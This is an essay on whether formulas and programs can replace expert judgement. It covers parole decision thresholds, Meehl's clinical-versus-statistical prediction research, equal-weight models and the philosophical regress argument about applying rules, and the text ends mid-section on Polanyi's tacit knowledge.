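# Can formal decision procedures replace human judgement? The arguments, and the case for testing them by experiment

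## What is in dispute: the parts of a decision and which of them can be formalised

The dispute over formal decision procedures is about how far an explicit formula, rule or program can replace a person's judgement in deciding what to do. It is older than the computer. The philosophers, psychologists, economists, lawyers and computer scientists who have taken part in it have not always meant the same thing by a decision.

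A *decision procedure* is any way of getting from information about a case to a choice, whether in someone's head, on paper or in a program. A *mechanical procedure* is a decision procedure with fixed steps, so the same inputs always give the same output. It doesn't need a machine; a clerk who adds up a points table by hand is following a mechanical procedure. *Expert judgement*, which older studies call clinical judgement, is a person's informal weighing of a case, which they cannot fully state as steps. For example, a parole board member uses expert judgement when she reads a file, talks to the prisoner and votes.

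### The parts of a decision

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it is only the selection of a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes the work that leads to the selection, such as finding out which options are available and evaluating them. The dispute is about decisions in the broad sense, since even a coin toss can make one in the narrow sense.

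Taken broadly, a decision has at least six parts: collecting facts about the case, listing the options, predicting what will happen under each (*prediction*), ranking or weighing the possible outcomes by how good or bad they are (*valuation*), choosing, and having the authority to choose. Having that authority is different from being good at choosing. Moor points out that many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power.

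Theorists have tended to start in the middle of this list. In *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013) criticise the main schools of decision research for treating a decision as a choice among options that somebody has already laid out. In practice, a doctor or a fire commander must first notice that a decision is needed, then work out the options and the criteria for comparing them.

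People can formalise some of these parts without formalising the others. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) describes how Pennsylvania's parole board began using computer forecasts to help inform its release decisions. The program contributes a prediction, and the board still makes the decision. This is *decision support*, in which a system informs or recommends while a person keeps the final choice. In an *automated decision*, no person makes that choice. Asking whether a whole decision can be formalised is therefore too coarse, since the answer may differ from one part to the next.

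### A parole decision with two options

Suppose a board must either hold a prisoner or release him, and let p be the chance that he would reoffend if released. If the board holds someone who would not have reoffended, the loss, L1, falls mainly on the prisoner and his family. If it releases someone who does reoffend, the loss, L2, falls mainly on the victims. For simplicity, assume that the two correct decisions cause no loss.

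| | He would not reoffend | He would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | L1 | 0 |
| Release | 0 | L2 |

The *expected loss* of an option is each possible loss multiplied by its chance, added up. Holding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, and releasing has one of p × L2. Holding is therefore the better option when p × L2 is greater than (1 − p) × L1, which rearranges to

p > L1 / (L1 + L2).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the board thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a needless detention, the losses are 4 and 1 and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. If it thinks a wrongful release is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/10, or 0.10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the losses, so losses of 40 and 10 give the same threshold as 4 and 1.

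If the board releases a hundred prisoners, each with p = 0.15, it should expect 15 to reoffend. If it holds them all, it should expect to hold 85 needlessly. With a loss of 1 for each person held needlessly and 4 for each person released who reoffends, the expected loss is 60 from releasing them and 85 from holding them, so the board should release them. If the second loss is 9 instead of 4, the expected loss from releasing them rises to 135, so the board should hold them. The change in that loss reverses all hundred decisions, even though the board has learned nothing new about any of the prisoners.

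The calculation is a simple case of a general rule, which is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. (Losses are utilities with the sign reversed.) Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe pretrial detention in the same way, with two possible actions and a threshold on estimated risk.

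Giving correct decisions a value of zero is a simplification that affects the threshold. If a correct release instead counts as a gain of 1, with losses of 1 and 4 for the two errors, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) therefore has the decision-maker evaluate all four outcomes, and allows that she may also be averse to risk or care about what people deserve.

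### Where the disputes enter

The oldest dispute is over whether a formula or a person who knows the case should estimate p. Another question is which event p is the chance of. Nobody observes reoffending directly. The records contain only arrests and convictions, and Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police in the United States often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly minor drug use. A formula that predicts arrests very well may therefore overstate how likely some prisoners are to offend. Arrest here is a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for what the system's owners want.

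Then somebody has to set L1 and L2. Data on past prisoners can't settle whether the right ratio is four or nine. *Fairness in machine learning* says that how to weigh a defendant's claims against other people's is a substantive question, which seems plainly correct. Boards that never write a ratio down still act on one, and events can change it. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes the case of Michael Eric Ballard, who killed four people after his release, and notes that such errors press decision-makers to err the other way and imprison many people who were no danger. In the terms of the example, L2 rises after a murder, usually without anyone announcing it.

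Altering the losses moves the threshold, which trades one kind of error for the other. Improving p is different, because a less accurate forecast can increase both kinds of error. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) warns that discarding useful information from a parole forecast will probably mean more people held unnecessarily and more people released who should not have been.

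Moor would let computers make many decisions but never the decision about what our basic goals and values should be. This is close to letting the machine estimate p while people set the losses. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that values are too entangled in computer decision-making for anyone to keep them out. The parole case gives her some support. Whoever chooses to predict violent arrests, and to leave out arrests for minor crimes, has already judged which harms count, while apparently working only on p.

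The board also has options besides simply holding or releasing the man. It could release him to a supervised hostel, or on condition that he finishes a drug programme, or it could put off the hearing for six months. The formula can compare any of these once someone supplies the chances and the losses, but it does not help anyone think of them.

A related worry concerns facts that nobody listed. The prisoner may have had a stroke since his last assessment, and the form has no box for strokes. A possible circumstance like this, which would change which option is right, is a *contingency*. In *Machine-Made Justice*, an essay from the early 1960s, the economist Joseph Spengler argued that nearly every legal case contains something unique. A court has to consider such details when deciding whether a particular man committed a particular crime, although a scholar explaining what makes actions criminal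 can ignore most of them. Spengler feared that administrators with computers would force cases into whatever categories were available.

Authority remains in dispute even if the estimate of p is accurate, everyone accepts the losses, and no option or fact is missing. One can still ask whether a program, or the statistician who built it, may keep a man in prison.

### From Leibniz to thinking machines

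In the seventeenth century Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a notation that could express all knowledge, and a calculus for working on it, so that mistakes in law or ethics would show up as plainly as mistakes in arithmetic. His motto for hard disputes was "Let us calculate", and Smith (1998), in *Machine Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, names the whole idea "Leibnitz's fallacy". Leibniz had reservations of his own, though. Dascal, in *The Balance of Reason*, draws attention to a passage in which he grants that where strict proof is impossible people must weigh reasons and not merely count them, and adds that nobody has yet devised the scales. The jurists, he thought, had come closest. (Whether his work influenced modern logic or only anticipated it is still an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Influence on 19th Century Logic*; his most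 significant writings on formal logic came out only in the early twentieth century.)

Formal decision theory sets conditions for consistent preferences, but it does not settle how to weigh one outcome against another. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person choosing among gambles with known chances. They proved that if the person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), the person's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. In 1954 Leonard Savage dropped the assumption of known chances and derived both the utilities and the chooser's own probabilities from sufficiently consistent preferences among acts. A board can satisfy all of these conditions with a ratio of four or with a ratio of nine.

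Fox and colleagues note that the probabilities and utilities needed to apply the theory are often hard to estimate. In *Rational decision making*, the economist John Kay tells a possibly apocryphal story about a business school professor with a job offer from elsewhere. A colleague advises him to do what he teaches, which is to list the pros and cons, attach weights and probabilities, and maximise expected utility. The professor dismisses the advice as silly because this decision is serious.

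Herbert Simon and Allen Newell thought computers would overcome the difficulty. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of a talk from November 1957, divides problems into well-structured ones, which someone can state in numbers and solve by a known technique, and ill-structured ones, which include most of what matters to an executive. One of its examples is a manager drafting a sick-leave policy, who is looking for words rather than numbers. Simon and Newell claimed that programs that search by rules of thumb had begun to solve ill-structured problems too, and that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes long extracts from the talk.

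Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that Simon and Newell's program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's treatise on logic, one of them more elegantly than Russell and Whitehead had. Their forecasts were too optimistic. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These failed forecasts, which critics emphasised, are poor evidence about what computers can eventually do. Moor observes that any young science could be criticised for its early failures.

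### Rules that people wrote and rules that a program learned

By the 1970s researchers were building *expert systems*, programs that hold specialists' knowledge as written rules. Moor's example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It held more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw or an action to take when certain conditions were met. The doctor entered laboratory results, allergies and the site of the infection, and MYCIN recommended a therapy and could display the reasoning behind it. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

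Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which is older than MYCIN, looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features of the board. Samuel supplied the features, but unlike MYCIN, the program learned from experience. It played many games, some against itself, and adjusted the weights to reflect which features mattered and how much. It played badly at first and eventually beat a champion. Statistical learning applies the same idea to records, fitting a program's weights to thousands of past loans or paroles whose outcomes are known.

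Systems built from experts' stated rules and systems that learn their rules can both be mechanical procedures, since a learned formula gives the same output for the same input once its weights stop changing. They differ in where the rules come from, and several well-known objections depend on that difference. If experts cannot say how they judge, nobody can interview them and write the rules down. This is a serious problem for a system like MYCIN, but much less of one for a system like Samuel's, because nobody had to state the weights. With a learned system, somebody must still choose what the program is to predict, and it may go wrong on cases unlike those it learned from. Objections about values and authority apply to both kinds of system.

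Language-model agents also make it harder to say which parts of a decision can be formalised. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue a passage plausibly. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can look up records, run calculations and act. It can read a prisoner's file in ordinary prose and suggest options that nobody had listed, tasks that a parole formula leaves to people. Its operators still write rules for it in plain English, but it has learned from examples how to apply them. Many agents also choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same file can end in different recommendations. An agent that varies in this way is not a mechanical procedure in the strict sense.

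### Four positions

People who have argued about this fall roughly into four camps, though few fit neatly into one. Defenders of formal procedures hold that a formula usually predicts at least as well as an expert, and that people should therefore rely on formulas much more than they do. Ernest Burgess's parole study of 1928 and Paul Meehl's book of 1954 belong to this tradition. Their opponents hold that judgement rests on skills and a grasp of context that nobody can reduce to rules. A third camp thinks that deciding well depends mostly on how one searches and on creating new options, and that both sides concentrate too much on the moment of choice. Simon's term *procedural rationality*, which refers to the quality of the process rather than of the option chosen, belongs here. The fourth camp, whose clearest spokesman is Moor, holds that how well a procedure decides is an empirical question,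 to be settled by testing procedures on one kind of decision at a time.

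## The case for formal procedures: why a formula usually predicts at least as well as an expert

Defenders of formal procedures make their strongest claim about prediction. To predict whether a prisoner will keep to the conditions of his parole, an officer can read the file and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the facts in the file through a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, argue that the clerk will almost always do at least as well as the officer. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, first argued this at length in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

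The claim concerns how to combine facts once someone has them. A formula can use an expert's impressions, so a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" can be entered alongside his age. Meehl objected to the last step, in which a professional looks over everything and makes a forecast in his head. The formula and the professional's judgement can conflict, although many professionals reply that they use both and see no conflict. If an equation predicts that Jones will do well at dental school, and the admissions committee predicts from the same facts that he will do badly, the dean can't both admit him and reject him. Grove and Meehl say that such disagreements are common, so anyone who makes these decisions needs to know which method is right more often.

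In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein instead emphasise unwanted variation in judgement. Two officers who read the same file may disagree, and the same officer may judge it differently on Monday and on Friday. A fixed formula gives the same file the same answer every time, although the answer may be wrong.

### Burgess's parole table

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, published by the Illinois parole board in 1928. Burgess analysed the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his type of offence and his nationality. According to Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, a man earned a point for each category he fell into whose members had violated parole less often than parolees in general. Every point counted the same. Meehl's book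 gives the total number of parolees as 1,000, which Grove and Meehl correct to 3,000. Schuessler reprints Burgess's table, whose groups add up to 1,000 men.

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would do. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and that they made no prediction for a sizeable share of the men, while the points gave one for everybody. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, counts only two psychiatrists and gives their results separately. Of the men the first expected to violate parole,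 30% did; for the second, the figure was 51%, the same as for men with fewer than ten points. If Recht's figures are right, the second psychiatrist was as good as the formula at picking out failures, at least among the men he was willing to judge.

Judged only by the number of mistakes it prevents, the table is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the board predicts success for everyone with ten points or more and failure for everyone else. On the table's figures, it would be right about 722 of the 1,000 men, compared with 715 if it ignored the points and predicted success for everyone. Schuessler reports similarly disappointing results from later work. Across 22 published tables, using the table instead of making the same prediction for everyone reduced errors by an average of only 16%.

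Counting mistakes treats both kinds as equally bad, however. Take the board from the earlier parole example, which thinks a wrongful release four times as bad as a needless detention and so holds anyone whose risk is above 0.20. It would release the 405 men with twelve points or more, of whom 28 violated parole, and hold the other 595, of whom 338 would have kept to it. The total loss is 4 × 28 + 338, or 450. Holding everyone would cost 715 and releasing everyone 1,140. The table therefore cuts the loss by more than a third, although it hardly improves the number of correct guesses. (These totals flatter the table a little if, as Schuessler says, Burgess used the men's own outcomes to decide who got points. Grove and Meehl say that he relied on expert opinion.)

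### Meehl's book and the 136 studies

By 1954 Meehl had about twenty comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. (He had counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a later critic found a statistical error in it.) In 1943, for example, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those from an equation with two variables, an aptitude test score and high-school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They did about as well as the equation for women and less well for men.

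Wittman's 1941 study shows that a formula can predict well even when some of its inputs are subjective. She scored psychiatric patients on thirty items before electroshock treatment, including some highly interpretive judgements about character. Her scale correctly predicted the result for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

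Grove and his colleagues later looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared a human prediction with a mechanical one on a question of health or human behaviour. They found 136, with 617 separate comparisons. The experts included parole board members, social workers and medical specialists, and the questions ranged from diagnosis to business failure. The researchers left out studies in which the expert and the formula judged different people, because one might have had easier cases. They also required that both sides have the same information, or that one side have everything the other had and more. They kept the studies with unequal information because the side with more was always the expert, so any unfair advantage went to the expert.

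For each study they took the median difference in accuracy between the formula and the expert, and counted the result as clear only if that difference was at least about as large as the one between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard the formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The eight studies that favoured the expert had nothing obvious in common. Neither training nor experience made much difference to how well the experts did against the formula.

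The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), gives a slightly different count. According to Recht, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the studies, the two methods did about equally well in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in under 6%, or about 63, 65 and 8 studies. Grove and colleagues add that the formula's share of clear wins ranged from 33% to 47% depending on the analysis, and that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average.

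These results support the claim that a formula usually does at least as well as an expert, but not that it usually does better, since half the studies were roughly ties. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are generally cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But formulas aren't always cheaper. One commercial service charged about $30 to interpret a personality test that a clinician paid $30 an hour could usually interpret in under forty minutes.

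Particular studies can also be doubted. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe research on the Pennsylvania parole board, which in 1977 and 1978 followed its interviewers' recommendations in all but one of 743 cases. The interviewers had rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime. Researchers followed the parolees for a year and correlated the ratings with what happened, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best of the ratings had a correlation of 0.06. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22, which is better but still accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

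The Pennsylvania researchers saw only the prisoners whom the board released. If the interviewers were good at spotting the worst risks, those prisoners stayed in prison and were never counted. The board granted parole in about 85% of cases, which weakens this objection because relatively few people were left out. Dawes and colleagues complain that critics have to think up a new excuse of this kind for every study. That is a fair complaint about the literature as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection to the Pennsylvania study.

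### Consistency and models of judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked when a formula that imitates an expert will predict better than the expert. He used the ratings of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula to predict that clinician's ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses. When he checked both against the diagnoses, the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even when he built them on a small set of cases and tested them on new ones. Grove and Meehl say that this was true of all 29 clinicians, that the gain was small, and that it has appeared in 15 studies.

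A formula that copies a clinician's policy can predict better than the clinician because he doesn't apply that policy consistently. He may give one scale of the test a lot of weight in the morning and less after lunch, whereas the formula applies his average policy to every case. Suppose the formula's predictions correlate 0.35 with the true diagnosis, and the clinician's ratings correlate 0.8 with the formula's predictions. If his departures from the formula are unrelated to the diagnosis, his ratings will correlate 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.28, with the diagnosis, so his inconsistency lowers the correlation by a fifth.

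This calculation assumes that the departures are worthless, but a defender of expert judgement would say that some of them reflect insight. Dawes and colleagues describe research that splits a judge's ratings into a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, a random part, and a steady remainder that might reflect intuition or a feel for patterns. They report that only the first part is related to what happens. The experts may well have seen patterns that the formula left out, but this did not make their predictions more accurate.

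Practice with feedback helps less than one might expect. In an earlier study by Goldberg, judges completed 861 trials and learned immediately after each profile whether they had been right. According to Grove and Meehl, the judges still did not come close to the accuracy of a formula that gave four test scores equal weight.

### Why equal weights do nearly as well

Burgess gave every factor one point because doing so was simple. Robyn Dawes defends such formulas in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). A "proper" linear model is a weighted sum whose weights give the best fit to past cases. An "improper" one gets its weights in some other way, such as from intuition, from imitating a judge, or by making them all equal. Dawes presents evidence that even improper models predict better than clinical intuition.

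To see why the weights matter so little, suppose a parole formula uses two scores out of ten, one for past convictions and one for breaking prison rules, and the best weights are 2 and 1.

| Prisoner | Convictions | Rule-breaking | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 25 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 22 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
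| E | 3 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The two formulas rank the prisoners in the same order except for C and D, who change places because D scores high on one measure and low on the other. Such prisoners are uncommon when the two measures tend to rise together, as convictions and rule-breaking probably do. If the two scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the equal-weight totals have a correlation of 0.98 with the best-weighted totals. If the best-weighted totals had a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, the equal-weight totals would have a correlation of about 0.39.

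The argument holds only if each measure counts in the right direction. If it does, equal weights have an advantage, because nobody has to estimate them. Weights fitted to one clinic's patients may suit another clinic badly, and Grove and Meehl say that where the best weights for two populations differ a lot, an unweighted sum usually generalises better. But in the 136 studies they reviewed, fitted weights gave the best results and unweighted sums did less well.

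Dawes's result also makes Goldberg's less striking. If almost any weights will do, a model of a judge may predict better than the judge without capturing anything special about how he thinks. Grove and Meehl admit they don't know whether Goldberg's formulas would have done better than an unweighted sum. Perhaps experts contribute mostly by knowing which facts matter and in which direction.

Dawes used formal screening while serving on the psychology department's admissions committee at the University of Oregon. He had found that grades alone predicted success in graduate school better than the committee did, and that a cut-off score could have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected without losing any it accepted. Before relying on the cut-off, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed it, then slipped in some who had failed it but seemed to have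 other strengths. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got ratings high enough to have a chance of admission. This test shows that the cut-off agreed with the committee, not that it picked the best students. The department later told potential applicants the formula and their chances of admission at different scores. Making a formula public is an advantage in itself. According to a comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an annotated reading list, risk formulas are more explicit and public than judges, and so easier to control and improve, even if they are no fairer or more accurate.

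### Recht's derivation

Recht gives a mathematical reason to expect results like Meehl's. Each person has recorded data and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster makes a prediction p from the data. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule S(p, y) assigns a penalty to the prediction, and the forecaster's score is the average penalty over all N people.

Two people with identical data must get the same prediction, since the forecaster has nothing else to go on. So sort the people into groups with identical data. If a group has n members and a share q of them have the outcome, its average penalty is

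q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The overall score is the sum of these group averages, each multiplied by n/N. The prediction for one group doesn't affect the penalty for any other, so the forecaster does best by making each group's average as small as possible. The only fact about a group's members that enters its average is q, how often the outcome occurs among them. Once the scoring rule is fixed, the best prediction for each group therefore depends only on q.

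The 110 men with eleven points in Burgess's table can be treated as having identical data. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The best prediction under this rule is the group's own rate, 0.227, which gives an average penalty of 0.176. A forecaster who is right on average but erratic might give half the men 0.03 and the other half 0.43, without knowing anything that separates them. His average penalty would rise to 0.216. The variation described by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein therefore makes predictions worse even when the errors cancel out.

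A different rule can change the best answer. If the penalties match the losses of the board with the 0.20 threshold, the best action is to hold the men with eleven points, whose rate is above the threshold, and release those with twelve, whose rate is 0.151.

The forecaster can know q exactly only with hindsight. In practice he has to use past rates and assume that the future will resemble them, an assumption that has often failed for parole tables. Schuessler describes a 1938 Illinois table based on the records of 9,000 parolees. When a researcher checked it against men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were on average about 13% lower than the table predicted. Lloyd Ohlin then worked out a way to correct the table every year using the latest cases. Grove and Meehl point out that experts also make mistakes when the world changes, because their experience comes from the past too.

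Small groups cause another problem. Burgess had 3,000 men, but 21 yes-or-no facts have more than two million possible combinations, so he could not estimate a rate for each one. Instead, he added up each man's points and treated men with similar totals as alike. The derivation shows that the best possible rule works from rates, but it doesn't show that an actual formula comes close to that rule.

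Recht says that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition", which seems to me to overstate the evidence.

The derivation assumes that the expert and the formula have the same data, but in most of the 136 studies the experts had more. If the extra facts were useful, the experts could have used them to divide people into finer groups and predict more accurately than the formula. The studies show that they seldom did, and the experts' inconsistency explains this better than the derivation does.

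### Whether the score settles the contest

Recht is critical of what his own argument implies. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, he says, the choice of score determines which procedure is best, and it is no surprise that statistics does well at a task defined in statistical terms. He calls this "metrical determinism". Doctors, judges and others who make decisions about people often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected cares more about his own case than about the average.

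The psychologist Gordon Allport made an older version of this complaint in 1942. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. Grove and Meehl reply with the case of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette, but may choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. Although he will play only once, and will either live or die, he would be foolish to think the odds don't matter.

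The revolver example shows that averages are relevant to a single case. It doesn't answer Recht's point about what the score leaves out, because everyone in the example agrees that only survival is at stake. Suppose a judge releases a woman partly so that she can look after her children. A score that counts only new arrests reflects the risk of releasing her but not the benefit to her children. The remedy is to include that benefit in the score, but a statistician can't say how much it should count.

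Meehl argued that "always the actuary will have the final word", even when an expert claims special insight into a case. He accepted that an expert may notice something decisive that no actuarial table covers. For example, a table may predict that a man will go to the cinema when the expert knows he has a broken leg. But an expert who says "this one is different" will say it again about other cases, and someone can count how often he is right. If his record in those cases is worse than the table's, he should defer to the table.

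This seems right for prediction, provided that somebody keeps a record. Grove and Meehl say that keeping one takes little work, since clinics make predictions every day and a trainee or clerk could tally the hits and misses. Without a tally, an expert's confidence in his own exceptions rests mostly on the ones he remembers.

### Doctors and prognostic models

Medicine provides the most serious counter-evidence. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' forecasts about patients with those of statistical models. Most measured accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome, such as death, than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect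 ranking scores 1. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors, a difference of two pairs of patients in every hundred.

The review also covers 124 direct comparisons from 29 of the studies. In 58 there was no significant difference, in 31 the model did better, and in 35 the doctors did. So the models did at least as well in 72% of the comparisons. The equivalent figure for Grove's studies is 94%, although he defined a difference by the size of the gap, not by statistical significance. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias, which makes the review weak evidence for either side. Its results are still hard to reconcile with Grove and Meehl's claim that the literature is almost completely consistent.

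Dawes and colleagues had already noticed that most of the exceptions came from medicine. In one study from 1989, an intensive-care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. They suggest that the specialist, who had examined the patients and taken their histories, may have picked up useful signs that the system didn't have. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than such judgements at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Dawes and colleagues advise finding out what the doctors are seeing and adding it to the model.

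The AUC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate, because it measures only whether a forecaster puts patients in the right order. A doctor who doubled every risk would have the same AUC, but a patient with a true risk of 0.12 would appear to be at 0.24 and might get a treatment meant for people above 0.20. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if about 20% of the patients to whom he gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome, and a decision-maker needs calibrated forecasts to use a threshold. Only four of the studies compared doctors and models on calibration, and the models did better.

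### The limits Meehl set

Meehl made his claim only for questions that have a small set of possible answers and where the relevant facts are in a form that a formula can use. Recht says that readers often mistakenly think Meehl wanted to do away with clinicians.

Somebody has to get the facts into that form, which can take expertise. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study in which pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated each slide on nine features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. The pathologists had seen something useful on the slides, and the formula depended on their ratings.

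Formulas can use a wider range of facts now than in 1954. In 1986 Meehl noted that computers could still barely recognise printed characters, but Recht points out that language models can now process the notes in a patient's electronic record. Clinicians may therefore do less of the work of turning observations into data than Meehl expected.

The restriction to a few possible answers rules out much of what professionals do. Whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide if she goes home is a yes-or-no question that past cases can help answer. What is troubling her, and what might make going home safer, are open-ended questions. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for such questions. Recht worries that institutions will force them into multiple-choice form so that a formula can answer them.

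## The case that judgement cannot be reduced to rules

Meehl left open-ended questions to the clinician. Some philosophers go further and argue that even a yes-or-no question needs judgement that no rule can replace. Their case doesn't depend on whether people or formulas predict better. A formula may forecast parole violations more accurately than any officer, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular act was a violation.

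Much of the dispute depends on what "rule" means. A *stated rule* is an instruction that one person can write down and another can follow, such as a line in a parole manual. A computer program also follows rules in the sense that its steps are fixed, even if they are arithmetic on billions of numbers that nobody could read as instructions. An argument that judgement can't be reduced to stated rules may therefore leave open whether a program can do the same job.

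### Rules for applying rules

Immanuel Kant gave the classic version of the regress argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In outline:

1. A general rule does not mention the particular case, so whoever uses it must decide whether the case falls under it.
2. If a further rule guides that decision, whoever uses the further rule must decide whether and how it applies.
3. This can't go on for ever, because people do manage to apply rules.
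4. So at some point a person applies a rule without another rule for applying it.

Kant called this ability judgement. He thought that people could practise it but not teach it. He remarked that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them.

Suppose a parole board's manual requires it to hold anyone who has been violent in prison, and a prisoner has shoved another man out of a queue. The board decides that violence means any deliberate use of force against a person. Next month it hears the case of a prisoner who dragged a friend away from a fight, and it has to judge whether that was violent too. *Mathematics, Morality & Machines* (Byers and Schleifer, 2010) describes the same difficulty in a classroom. The children may all agree that cruelty is wrong, but that principle doesn't help them work out whether a particular punishment was cruel.

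Ludwig Wittgenstein extended this argument in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who learns to add two, gets as far as 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, believing he is continuing in the same way. The pupil can also misunderstand any explanation the teacher offers. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they do. On his view, training and shared practice end the regress.

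The argument seems sound as far as step 4, but it does not mention machines. Concluding that a machine can't judge requires a further premise, that a machine can only consult and interpret rules. That premise is false even of a pocket calculator, whose circuits produce a sum without interpreting an instruction to add.

However, a calculator can't decide what to add. With Burgess's points or with MYCIN, a person supplied that judgement by deciding which facts to enter. A learned system can take over some of this work. If officers have marked ten thousand incident reports as violent or not violent, a program can learn from them to mark the next report without a definition of violence. It has then learned by practice something nobody could have taught it as a rule, which is close to what Kant described.

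The program's standard of correctness still comes from the officers. If they would disagree about the man who dragged his friend away, training can reproduce the majority's view but can't show that the majority is right. Legal philosophers describe such cases using H. L. A. Hart's phrase, the "open texture" of rules. People who write instructions for language-model agents run into the regress too. An operator who tells an agent not to help with anything cruel has to rely on what the model has already learned about cruelty, because the model would also have to work out how to apply any explanation of the word.

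### Skills that nobody can state

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book he discussed cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into each wobble along a curve that depends on their speed and how far they are leaning. A physicist can write down the formula for this curve, but most cyclists have never heard of it, and knowing it would not help them balance.

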